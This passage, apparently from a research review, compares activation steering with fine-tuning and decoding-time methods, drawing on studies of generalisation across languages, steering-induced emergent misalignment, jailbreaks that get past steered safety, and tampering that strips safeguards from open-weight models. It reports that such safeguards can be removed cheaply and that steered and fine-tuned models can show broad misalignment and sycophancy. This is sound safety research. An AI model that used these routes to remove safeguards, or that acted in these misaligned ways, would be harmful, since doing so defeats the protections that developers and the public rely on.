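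One constant shift can help a model write a different phrase in every picture because attention in the frozen network mixes the shift with the prompt's own activations. Meral and colleagues tested this by making the image part of the network read the text activations of the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the gain in showing text remained. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept 26.4% of its gain in the same test, so both interventions seem to work largely through the same route. Training or steering the model for human preference also roughly halved the variety in its pictures for a given prompt.

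The vectors only partly reproduced the effect of training that had taught the original model something new. DreamBooth, a form of supervised fine-tuning, teaches an image model to draw a particular person or object from a few pictures. Fixed vectors recovered 68% to 83% of its gain for six fictional people, and a weight update with the same number of parameters recovered more. An update of that size had shown no detectable advantage over the vectors when the training was reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly directs a model towards things it can already do.

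If this is right, a model steered by well-fitted vectors and a model trained by reinforcement learning may be nearly the same system, and we would have little reason to expect them to differ on new inputs. The evidence for language models is thinner. Meral and colleagues cite work by Sinii and colleagues, who trained steering vectors with a reward for correct maths answers and matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. The image results also come mostly from new prompts of a familiar kind. The vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain on prompts that the original model usually failed, but those prompts may have been difficult without being unfamiliar.

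### English vectors in four other languages

SteerScope is a set of tests that compares steering with fine-tuning and prompting on inputs in new languages. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 23 methods on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make a model include a given concept in its answers. For each concept, the researchers generated 72 pairs of answers to the same instructions, with the concept in only one answer in each pair.

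GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how well it addressed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any of the three is zero.

An answer that scores 2 on every measure gets an overall score of 2. If only its relevance score drops to 1, the overall score is 1.5. If relevance drops to 0, the overall score is 0, however clearly the answer expresses the concept.

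Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English prompts and kept it fixed. They then gave the models the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the share of the English improvement that survives:

retention = (average gain in O over the four languages) / (gain in O in English).

Each gain is relative to the original model in the same language. Otherwise, if a model wrote worse Korean than English even without steering, steering would appear to lose its effect in Korean.

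The table gives the gain in English, then the average gain in the other languages. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A-PSR, the strongest steering method, combines learned vectors at every layer with gates that vary their strength.

| Method | 2B model: gains | Retention | 9B model: gains | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.84, 0.85 | 100% | 1.03, 0.98 | 95% |
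| LoRA | 0.80, 0.74 | 92% | 0.69, 0.65 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73, 0.49 | 68% | 0.59, 0.49 | 83% |
| A-PSR | 0.95, 0.87 | 92% | 1.18, 1.13 | 96% |
| HyperSteer | 0.58, 0.34 | 57% | 0.91, 0.70 | 76% |
| Mean difference | 0.22, 0.10 | 46% | 0.35, 0.30 | 88% |
| Linear probe | 0.09, 0.03 | not reported | 0.21, 0.26 | 123% |

HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a vector from a written description of the concept. The full fine-tuning figures come from only 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger, while the figures for every other method come from 50.

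The best steering method carried over to new languages as well as LoRA did, and better than full fine-tuning. On the smaller model, a good prompt did better than all of them. The plain mean-difference vector did badly there because its answers became less relevant and less fluent in the new languages. It reduced relevance by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and it reduced fluency by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Its gain in concept expression was 0.31 in both cases.

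Full fine-tuning had nearly the opposite problem, as its gain in concept expression fell from 1.17 to 0.88 while the damage to relevance and fluency hardly changed. A trained behaviour can fade on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a fixed vector is added to the activations on every input, even where it stops the model from producing a good answer.

Methods other than fixed vectors also cause such damage. On the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough effect to compare. Of these, 11 reduced relevance more outside English than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. The loss of relevance rose from 0.30 in English to 0.47 in other languages for LoRA, from 0.48 to 0.58 for A-PSR, and from 0.11 to 0.20 even for the tailored prompt.

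The retention ratio can mislead when the English effect is small. Yang and colleagues don't report it for gains below 0.1, but the problem remains above that cut-off. The linear probe on the 9B model has a retention of 123%, which comes from an increase of 0.05 on a scale that runs to 2, and its gain in the other languages was still less than a quarter of A-PSR's. A method that already damages English answers also has less to lose, so it can have high retention and still perform poorly. The average over four languages could hide a collapse in one of them. The test also measures whether the model works a concept into an answer, which is very different from refusing a dangerous request.

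SteerScope also measures eleven side effects in English, including losses in knowledge, maths and safety. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but worsened these measures by an average of 11 and 12 percentage points, respectively. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt without also causing more damage. On each model, this held in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures.

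Steering had a clearer advantage over fine-tuning when there were fewer examples. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, LoRA's overall gain on the 9B model was 0.09, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR and 0.21 for the mean-difference vector.

### How far a behaviour spreads to new subjects

A developer may want a behaviour to carry over to new subjects or to stay within one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this with undesirable behaviours. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers about others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy in separate experiments.

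The two rates followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For medicine and home repairs, one line fitted all five models and accounted for 97% of the variation. Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe answers only by making the model learn the behaviour less well.

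Training only the first three layers gave a slope, b, of 0.63 for this pair of subjects, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If both lines had a = −0.5, a model that gave unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions would also give them to about 78% of repair questions after early-layer training and 59% after late-layer training. In pooled results, late-layer training gave the shallower slope for all ten pairs of subjects. Sycophancy, however, appeared almost as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers were trained.

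To test steering, Mukherjee and colleagues built vectors from a fine-tuned model and added them to the original Qwen2.5-14B, one layer at a time. Vectors added at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result because it comes from one model and the slopes were noisy, especially at layers where steering had little effect. Still, it suggests that a developer can limit how far a trained behaviour spreads by choosing which layers to train, and that choosing a layer for a steering vector may not give the same control.

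Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared emergent misalignment in fine-tuned and steered versions of six open models. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, here insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated areas. The steering vectors came from the fine-tuned models. The researchers gave the models two standard sets of harmful requests and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

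| Version of the model | StrongREJECT, range over six models | HEx-PHI, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% to 3% | 0% to 4% |
| Fine-tuned | 1% to 22% | 7% to 33% |
| Steered | 11% to 58% | 15% to 62% |

The steered version had the higher rate for every model on both sets. Its harmful answers also contained less unrequested code, so steering seems to have reproduced the general shift in behaviour but less of the narrow tendency to write code.

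This doesn't establish that steered behaviour spreads further than trained behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues compare slopes, which account for how strongly a model shows the behaviour on the training subject, while Cao and colleagues compare total rates, which would have been different with stronger or weaker steering. Cao and colleagues also found no comparable rise with vectors from models trained on secure code, so the result depends on the vector and doesn't imply that all steering causes broad misbehaviour.

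### Requests in disguise

Steering can also weaken safety when its purpose is harmless. Many models refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as explaining how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four small open models to refuse fewer of these. Steering is specific if it changes only what the developer intended, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated skills, control specificity means that it still refuses harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it still refuses them when the inputs change.

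Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods, using versions designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. The methods mostly achieved their purpose and left general abilities largely intact. To change the inputs, the researchers put each of 25 jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's refusals) in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which made 2,500 tests. The table gives the original model's safety score, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

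| Model | Plain harmful requests | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

Jailbreaks reduced safety for every method on every model, but a developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that most of the methods were safe.

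The activations may explain this. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations much closer to those of harmless requests. As a simple example, suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 5, the prop-knife question scores 1, and a disguised harmful request scores 1.5. If a steering vector subtracts 2 from every score, the model answers the prop-knife question and still refuses the plain harmful request, which now scores 3. But the disguised request, which the original model refused by only a small margin, falls to −0.5, and the model answers it.

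A reward model that scores finished answers may still detect this failure, because the answer contains harmful instructions even if the request looked innocent. A steering vector does not check the finished answer. Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the vector on examples of jailbreaks, though they doubt that this would protect against new ones. They report the same loss of robustness when steering models to stay faithful to the information provided.

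Cao and colleagues did not compare steering with fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show that training would have been safer. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning, with no harmful purpose, also made models less safe. It seems fair to conclude that a steering vector can appear safe on familiar inputs but make a model less safe on unfamiliar ones, and that fine-tuning needs the same test.

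### The behaviour, the method and the size of the model

Steering works better for some behaviours than for others. Bas and Novak scored how well steering and prompting produced different behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0 to 100. Steering slightly outperformed prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9), but did much worse than prompting on character types such as pirates (67.1 to 88.7) and public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 to 89.1). Playing Marie Curie takes knowledge of her life and work as well as a manner of speaking. This fits the image experiments, in which fixed vectors reproduced most of what reinforcement learning had done but did less well at a new face. A vector might make a medical assistant more cautious, but would be poorly suited to teaching it that doctors have stopped prescribing a certain drug.

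How well steering holds up on new inputs also depends on the method. The results in which steering matched training came from optimised vectors, often at many layers and sometimes with a variable strength. Vectors made by averaging contrasting examples, which is the original method and the one that needs the least compute, did worse in both the image experiments and SteerScope. A-PSR's match with LoRA across languages is therefore good evidence that steering *can* hold a behaviour on new inputs as well as one common form of training does, but not that a typical steering vector will.

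It is uncertain how much of this applies to larger models. The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and SteerScope, which has the most direct comparison across inputs, stopped at 9 billion. In SteerScope, the mean-difference vector's retention rose from 46% on the smaller model to 88% on the larger, and HyperSteer's rose from 57% to 76%. The improvement could come from the size of the model, the position of the steered layer or both, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for single-layer methods in both models. That layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger. Cao and colleagues found that steering had its strongest effects around the middle of a model, as did Mukherjee and colleagues.

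Steering also requires access to a model's activations, as Goyal and Daumé point out, and users of closed models don't have it. Outside researchers can repeat these comparisons on larger open models, but only the companies that run the leading closed models, or evaluators they give access to, can test steering on those models.

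## Removal by someone who holds the weights

A company that runs its own model controls the weights, the decoding program and any steering vectors. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run copies with their own software. A behaviour then lasts in those copies only if it comes with the weights and survives any changes those people make to them.

### Where each behaviour sits

A decoding-time method, such as the selection step in the earlier example of short answers, is software around the model, so anyone who runs the weights can leave it out. This takes no skill or extra computing power. The same is true of a steering vector that a program adds while the model runs. Fine-tuned behaviour comes with every copy of the weights, but anyone who has a copy can try to remove it with further training. Embedded steering lies in between, because the developer edits the weights without training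 them and every copy then includes the edit.

| Source of the behaviour | Hosted model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time method, or a vector added at run time | The provider applies it to every request | Whoever runs the model decides whether to apply it |
| Embedded steering | Stays in place, though further training can cancel its effect | Comes with the weights, though further training can cancel its effect |
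| Fine-tuning | Stays in place unless further training erodes it | Comes with the weights, but the holder can train it away |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. It still recommends publishing filters alongside the weights, because they prevent some accidents and deter unskilled misusers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), however, holds that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, including safety training, so a defence can only make removal more expensive.

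That expense protects the public only until one capable group pays it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation.

On a hosted model, the decoding-time method may be more durable than training. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, which can weaken its trained safeguards, but the provider can still run the same output filter on the customer's version.

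A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to remove a behaviour from the copies other people hold. After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw or correct those copies, even if the model turns out to have an unwanted behaviour.

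### How much training it takes

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched over 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They set this limit because tampering can make a model both compliant and useless. Without the limit, the most harmful fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

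In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

Five of the 21 models had training designed to resist tampering. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Defences can work against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a deliberately weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without the tuning.

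Researchers usually measure how hard a safeguard is to remove by counting the fine-tuning steps needed, where each step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who put the real figure at only several hundred, based on measurements by outside teams.

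*A Few Steps Further* (2026) gives one reason for the gap. The developer must settle on a defence before release, but the attacker decides afterwards how long to train, so a test that stops after a chosen number of training steps gives little assurance that the defence would survive a hundred more. The paper follows six defences as training continues and finds that they weaken. It also describes work by Qi and colleagues, who overturned published claims for two defences with changes as small as a different random seed.

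A more thorough approach is to filter hazardous material out of the original training data, so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for knowledge of whole scientific fields but doesn't make simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, any more durable. It is therefore little help to a developer who wants a model to stay brief or cautious.

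Its durability is in dispute even for knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines results from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered model had resisted relearning. The paper reproduces that resistance cheaply in an unfiltered model by changing its parameterisation, the way its weights express the function it computes. A toy model shows how this is possible. Let the output be w·x, and write w as c·u, where c is a fixed number and training adjusts u. One step of gradient descent then changes w by

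Δw = −η · c² · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss, the error that training reduces. With c = 0.1, the model learns a hundredth as fast as with c = 1, although it computes the same outputs and knows the same things. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once parameterisation is taken into account.

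### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential explanation for this fragility. It suggested that language models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the original training on a large body of text.

Their argument starts from data compression. A text that a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict its data therefore amounts to training it to compress that data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the largest body of text.

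Ji and colleagues treat all of a model's training data as a single pool with three parts: the pretraining data, a much smaller alignment set, and a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the pretraining and alignment sets, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the model's KL divergence from each of them as the new data come in. Under an assumption about how the probabilities in each dataset are distributed, they derive a relationship of roughly this form:

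N₁ · Δ₁ ≈ N₂ · Δ₂.

They compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Likewise, if the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, new training moves the model about 10,000 times as far from its alignment data as from its pretraining data.

This model's weakness is that it pools the training data and so ignores its order. Fine-tuning is powerful partly because it comes last, and a language model that gave equal weight to everything it had read would hardly have responded to alignment. I trust the theorem more for the direction of the effect than for its size.

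Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which was "resistance", meaning that moving away from the pretrained model is harder than moving back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saved each model at three points during training, and then trained each saved version on answers written by another. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This evidence is fairly indirect, because a lower loss can also mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

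"Rebound" means that a more thoroughly aligned model falls back faster when trained on the opposite behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more good examples behaved better at first but worse after the second round of training. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which is discouraging if the trend continues at today's scale, though the largest model compared had only 7 billion parameters.

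Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory that does take the order of training into account. Let s be the probability that the model's answer will turn out to be aligned. Among aligned answers, let aᵢ be the probability that the next token is i, and let bᵢ be the same probability among the other answers. The new training data have token i next with frequency pᵢ. In the simplest version of the theory, one step of fine-tuning changes s in proportion to

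s(1 − s) · [ −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ ].

The terms with squares are the rebound, which depends only on the model's current behaviour, and the last term is the effect of the new data. Suppose a model is aligned 90% of the time. If all its aligned answers open with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the first term is −0.9. If they open with ten equally common tokens, the sum is 0.1 and the first term is −0.09. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily than one that has learned many ways to refuse.

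Their experiments support this. Safety fell faster in models trained on a fixed refusal template than in models trained on varied refusals, even when the second round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Bad behaviour was just as unstable, and models trained on misaligned answers mostly recovered after a few training steps on harmless ones.

Earlier training still affected how models learned after its visible effect had gone. Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had returned to their starting level and repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This makes it easier for a developer to restore a lost safeguard, but a repaired model can also relapse after very little bad training. The theory covers fine-tuning by examples on limited data, and the experiments check the direction of its predictions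 without measuring the forces themselves.

### Embedded steering under further training

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how embedded steering edits fare when someone later trains the model for an ordinary purpose. One of their edits made answers shorter. They took a direction d in the model's activations that is associated with brevity and altered each relevant weight matrix W to

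W′ = W + a · d dᵀ W.

This edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged. With a = 0.5, a component of 2 becomes 3 and a component of 0 stays 0, so the edit can strengthen a tendency but can't create one.

The researchers measured the average length of answers to 300 questions that invite long explanations, each followed by a request for a very brief summary. They then trained each edited model in two separate runs. One used 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples) on general instructions, and the other used about 420 steps of reinforcement learning on a dialogue dataset. Neither run was meant to remove the edit. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

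| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The models differed sharply after supervised fine-tuning, which the averages don't show. The three Llama models were at least as brief as before, while SOLAR lost the whole effect and Qwen3-14B lost 71% of it. Qwen's answers were short to begin with, so its loss was only ten tokens. After reinforcement learning, all five models stayed brief. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this, because the same training on unsteered models left their answers at 95.9 tokens on average. Glass and colleagues report no such figure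 for unsteered models after supervised fine-tuning, so the training data may account for some of the Llama models' brevity.

Training reversed almost none of the edit, so reversal doesn't explain SOLAR's long answers. In the brevity runs with supervised fine-tuning, training reversed at most 0.1% of the edit's change to the matrices' strength along d. Across all 20 runs in the full study, which included a second behaviour, it reversed at most 0.79% of an edit, even where the behaviour had returned completely. The updates affected the edited direction about three times as much as a random one, but they were nearly at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Training apparently restored the old behaviour through another mechanism, which the researchers didn't trace.

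So the behaviour was lost even though the change to the weights lasted. An auditor who finds the edit intact in a downloaded model has learned very little about how the model acts, and needs to test its answers. Repair may also be harder, because applying the same edit again won't remove the recovered behaviour if it no longer depends on d. Glass and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend steering at run time wherever the operator can, because the operator can then compute a new vector for the retrained model. Run-time steering may therefore be easier for an operator to maintain, even though a hostile user could switch it off.

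Glass and colleagues warn against using the last two columns to rank kinds of training, because the runs used different data and settings. Supervised fine-tuning had more than twice as many steps and ten times the learning rate, so it may simply have changed the model more. They also didn't train a model to be brief and give it the same treatment, so the results don't show whether embedded brevity lasts longer than trained brevity.

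### Accidental erosion and a repair outside the weights

Trained safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from a public set of instructions. When the examples were chosen at random, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

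The choice of examples made a large difference. The researchers ranked them by gradient size, which measures how strongly each one would change the weights. Training on the top fifth raised the rates to 18.4% and 15.1%, compared with 5.8% and 4.9% for the middle fifth. The high-gradient examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones, as the elasticity argument predicts. Many were questions with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written at length. This is a problem for anyone training a model to be brief, because such examples teach brevity.

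The training objective also matters, at least in longer runs. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same data. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on school maths problems for up to 50,000 tokens, it was about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks under all six. By 400,000 tokens, plain fine-tuning on examples had become one of the two riskiest objectives. Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model associates it with the request. At 800,000 tokens, this method gave 73.5% accuracy and a 9.3% jailbreak success rate. These advantages are less clear when averaged over all training lengths. A KL penalty slowed the rise in jailbreak success in longer runs, but its average jailbreak rate on the maths data was 11.5%, against 8.5% for plain fine-tuning. On legal and cybersecurity data, the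 differences between objectives were within the margin of error.

A decoding-time layer can supply the missing behaviour without further training. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, pair a specialist model with a small, safety-trained "anchor" model. For the first few tokens of an answer, the program mixes the two models' predictions:

mixed probability = α · anchor + (1 − α) · specialist.

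Suppose, after a harmful request, the specialist gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.02, while the anchor gives "Sure" 0.01 and "Sorry" 0.95. With α = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.485 for "Sorry" and 0.405 for "Sure". The specialist then finishes the answer by itself, and an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The program completes three openings this way and uses another small model to pick the safest result.

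Across five models, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, both of which are sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, the medical specialist went from 40.2% to 91.7% and the finance specialist from 29.6% to 94.8%. These figures count standard refusal phrases. Classifiers that judged whether the answers were actually harmful found a smaller improvement on AdvBench, from 66.5% safe to 97.2%, partly because some of the original models' answers were incoherent and therefore harmless. Part of the gain also can't be described as restoring refusals, since two of the five were general models without safety training and the maths specialist had never learned to refuse.

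The layer takes about five times as much computation as the specialist alone, or twice as much in a simpler version with a single opening. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusals on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, from 5.6% to 40.0%. Refusals of WildJailbreak's longer, disguised requests rose only from 19.5% to 21.0% on average, because the anchor influences only the opening of an answer and harmful content can come later. Chawla and colleagues did not test attacks designed with the method in mind or attacks spread over several messages.

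The researchers conclude that safety "can be loaned at inference time" and isn't an intrinsic property of a model's weights. Safety supplied this way lasts only as long as the operator wants it. That suits a hospital running its own specialist model, but it doesn't restrain a stranger who downloads the same specialist. The safety also comes largely from training. When the researchers replaced the anchor with a version of the same size that had no safety training, refusals fell by about 25 percentage points. The anchor keeps its trained behaviour because the operator fine-tunes only the specialist.

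## Coherence within one response

Token-by-token reward guidance changes the odds of each next token, although the developer cares about the whole answer. Suppose a user asks how to get from Leeds to Lisbon. The guidance might favour "Fly" as the first word because flying is quick, then favour sentences about train tickets because rail is greener. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, but the answer is useless. A policy with a single aim would choose the first word to fit the rest of the answer it was going to write.

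Guidance can do this exactly, at least in principle. Incoherence comes from the approximations that programs use in practice.

### The exact rule

The rule relies on the soft value V. For a partial answer s,

V(s) = β log( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions of s ).

For a finished answer, V is simply the reward. For an empty one, it is β log Z. Adding up the target probabilities of all the answers that begin with s gives

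π*(s) = π₀(s) · exp(V(s)/β) / Z.

The probability of a next token t is the probability of s followed by t, divided by the probability of s. Z cancels, leaving

π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · exp( (V(s + t) − V(s)) / β ).

The program multiplies each token's usual probability by a factor that depends on how much the token raises or lowers the soft value, V. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole answer, every intermediate V cancels because it appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The result is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the target distribution. A program that follows the rule at every token therefore produces whole answers with the right probabilities, so steering one token at a time does not in itself cause incoherence.

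Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove the general version. Every distribution over whole answers that gives each of them some probability corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and the soft values obey

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(t | s) · exp(V(s + t)/β), with the sum over all next tokens t.

This is the soft Bellman equation, which *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) used to train policies with deep networks. As β approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, in which a position is worth as much as its best continuation.

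The soft value of a state s assumes that steering will continue. It equals the average reward that the best policy will earn from s onwards, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model that the policy will accumulate. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also makes the point that the value of continuing includes future KL penalties.

### A choice between two openings

Suppose β is 1 and an answer can open with *a* or *b*, to which the reference model assigns equal probability. The reward is 0 or 4 with equal chance after *a*, and always 2.5 after *b*. The soft value of *a* is log((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 3.33, and *b*'s is 2.5. The exact rule therefore opens with *a* about 70% of the time.

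Many programs instead use the average reward of the reference model's completions, which is 2 for *a* and 2.5 for *b*, so they start with *a* only 38% of the time.

| Guidance | Opens with a | Average reward | Divergence from π₀ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Average reward | 38% | 3.04 | 0.26 | 2.78 |
| Soft value | 70% | 3.49 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

When the program chooses the first token, it values *a* at 2, the average of its two endings, as if they were equally likely. That would be right if the program stopped steering after the first token. But it keeps steering, and once it has written *a*, it chooses the 4-point ending 98% of the time.

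The correspondence that Blondel and colleagues prove also runs backwards, from next-token probabilities to the reward for which they would be ideal. A useful test of a steered model is therefore how far that reward is from the one the developer chose. Write V̂(s) for the score that the program uses in place of the soft value, and A(s) for the value that the soft Bellman equation gives for s when the next tokens have scores V̂(s + t). If V̂ is correct for finished answers, then, apart from a constant,

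implied reward of y = r(y) + Σ [ V̂(s) − A(s) ], with the sum over the partial answers s on the way to y.

With soft values, every bracketed term is zero. In the example, average-reward guidance has V̂ = 2 and A = 3.33 after *a*, so it acts as the ideal policy would if every answer starting with *a* scored 1.33 points lower.

Average-reward guidance is common, and both *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) and controlled decoding use it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, prove that it can fail badly. In their example, one branch always earns a reward of 0.1. The other earns a reward of 1 for 5% of the reference model's completions and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.05. As β approaches zero, average-reward guidance always takes the first branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule takes the second and earns 1. The worse choice can even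 diverge more from the reference model. If that model takes the first branch only 1% of the time, always taking it gives a divergence of 4.6, compared with 3.0 for always reaching a completion that earns 1.

In experiments, the drawback of controlled decoding was clearer in divergence than in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the distribution of rewards that would follow each partial answer. Soft values for any β can be calculated from that distribution. With this model's guidance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.7% on competition maths problems, compared with 45.3% with controlled decoding and 43.9% without guidance. The divergence was 8.7, compared with 26.8 for controlled decoding.

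The arithmetic of right-or-wrong rewards probably explains some of this gap. If a partial answer leads to a correct solution with probability p, both the average reward and the soft value rise with p, so the two kinds of guidance favour the same tokens, but to different degrees. At β = 0.1, raising p from 50% to 100% doubles a token's weight under the exact rule but multiplies it by about 148 under average-reward guidance. The two systems also used different training data and loss functions, so soft values may not explain the whole gap.

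### Scores for unfinished answers

Some programs score partial answers with an ordinary reward model instead of a value function. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a model can give a partial answer any score, because its training compares only complete answers. A reward model could fit its training data perfectly and still score every partial answer at zero. The program would then have no guidance until the last token.

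Their remedy is to train the reward model on partial answers too, labelling the opening of a preferred answer as preferred. The scores are then no longer arbitrary, but they don't add up to a single policy. Let πᵢ be the ideal policy for answers cut off after i tokens, using the reward model's scores for those partial answers. Rashid and colleagues show that the program chooses token i in proportion to

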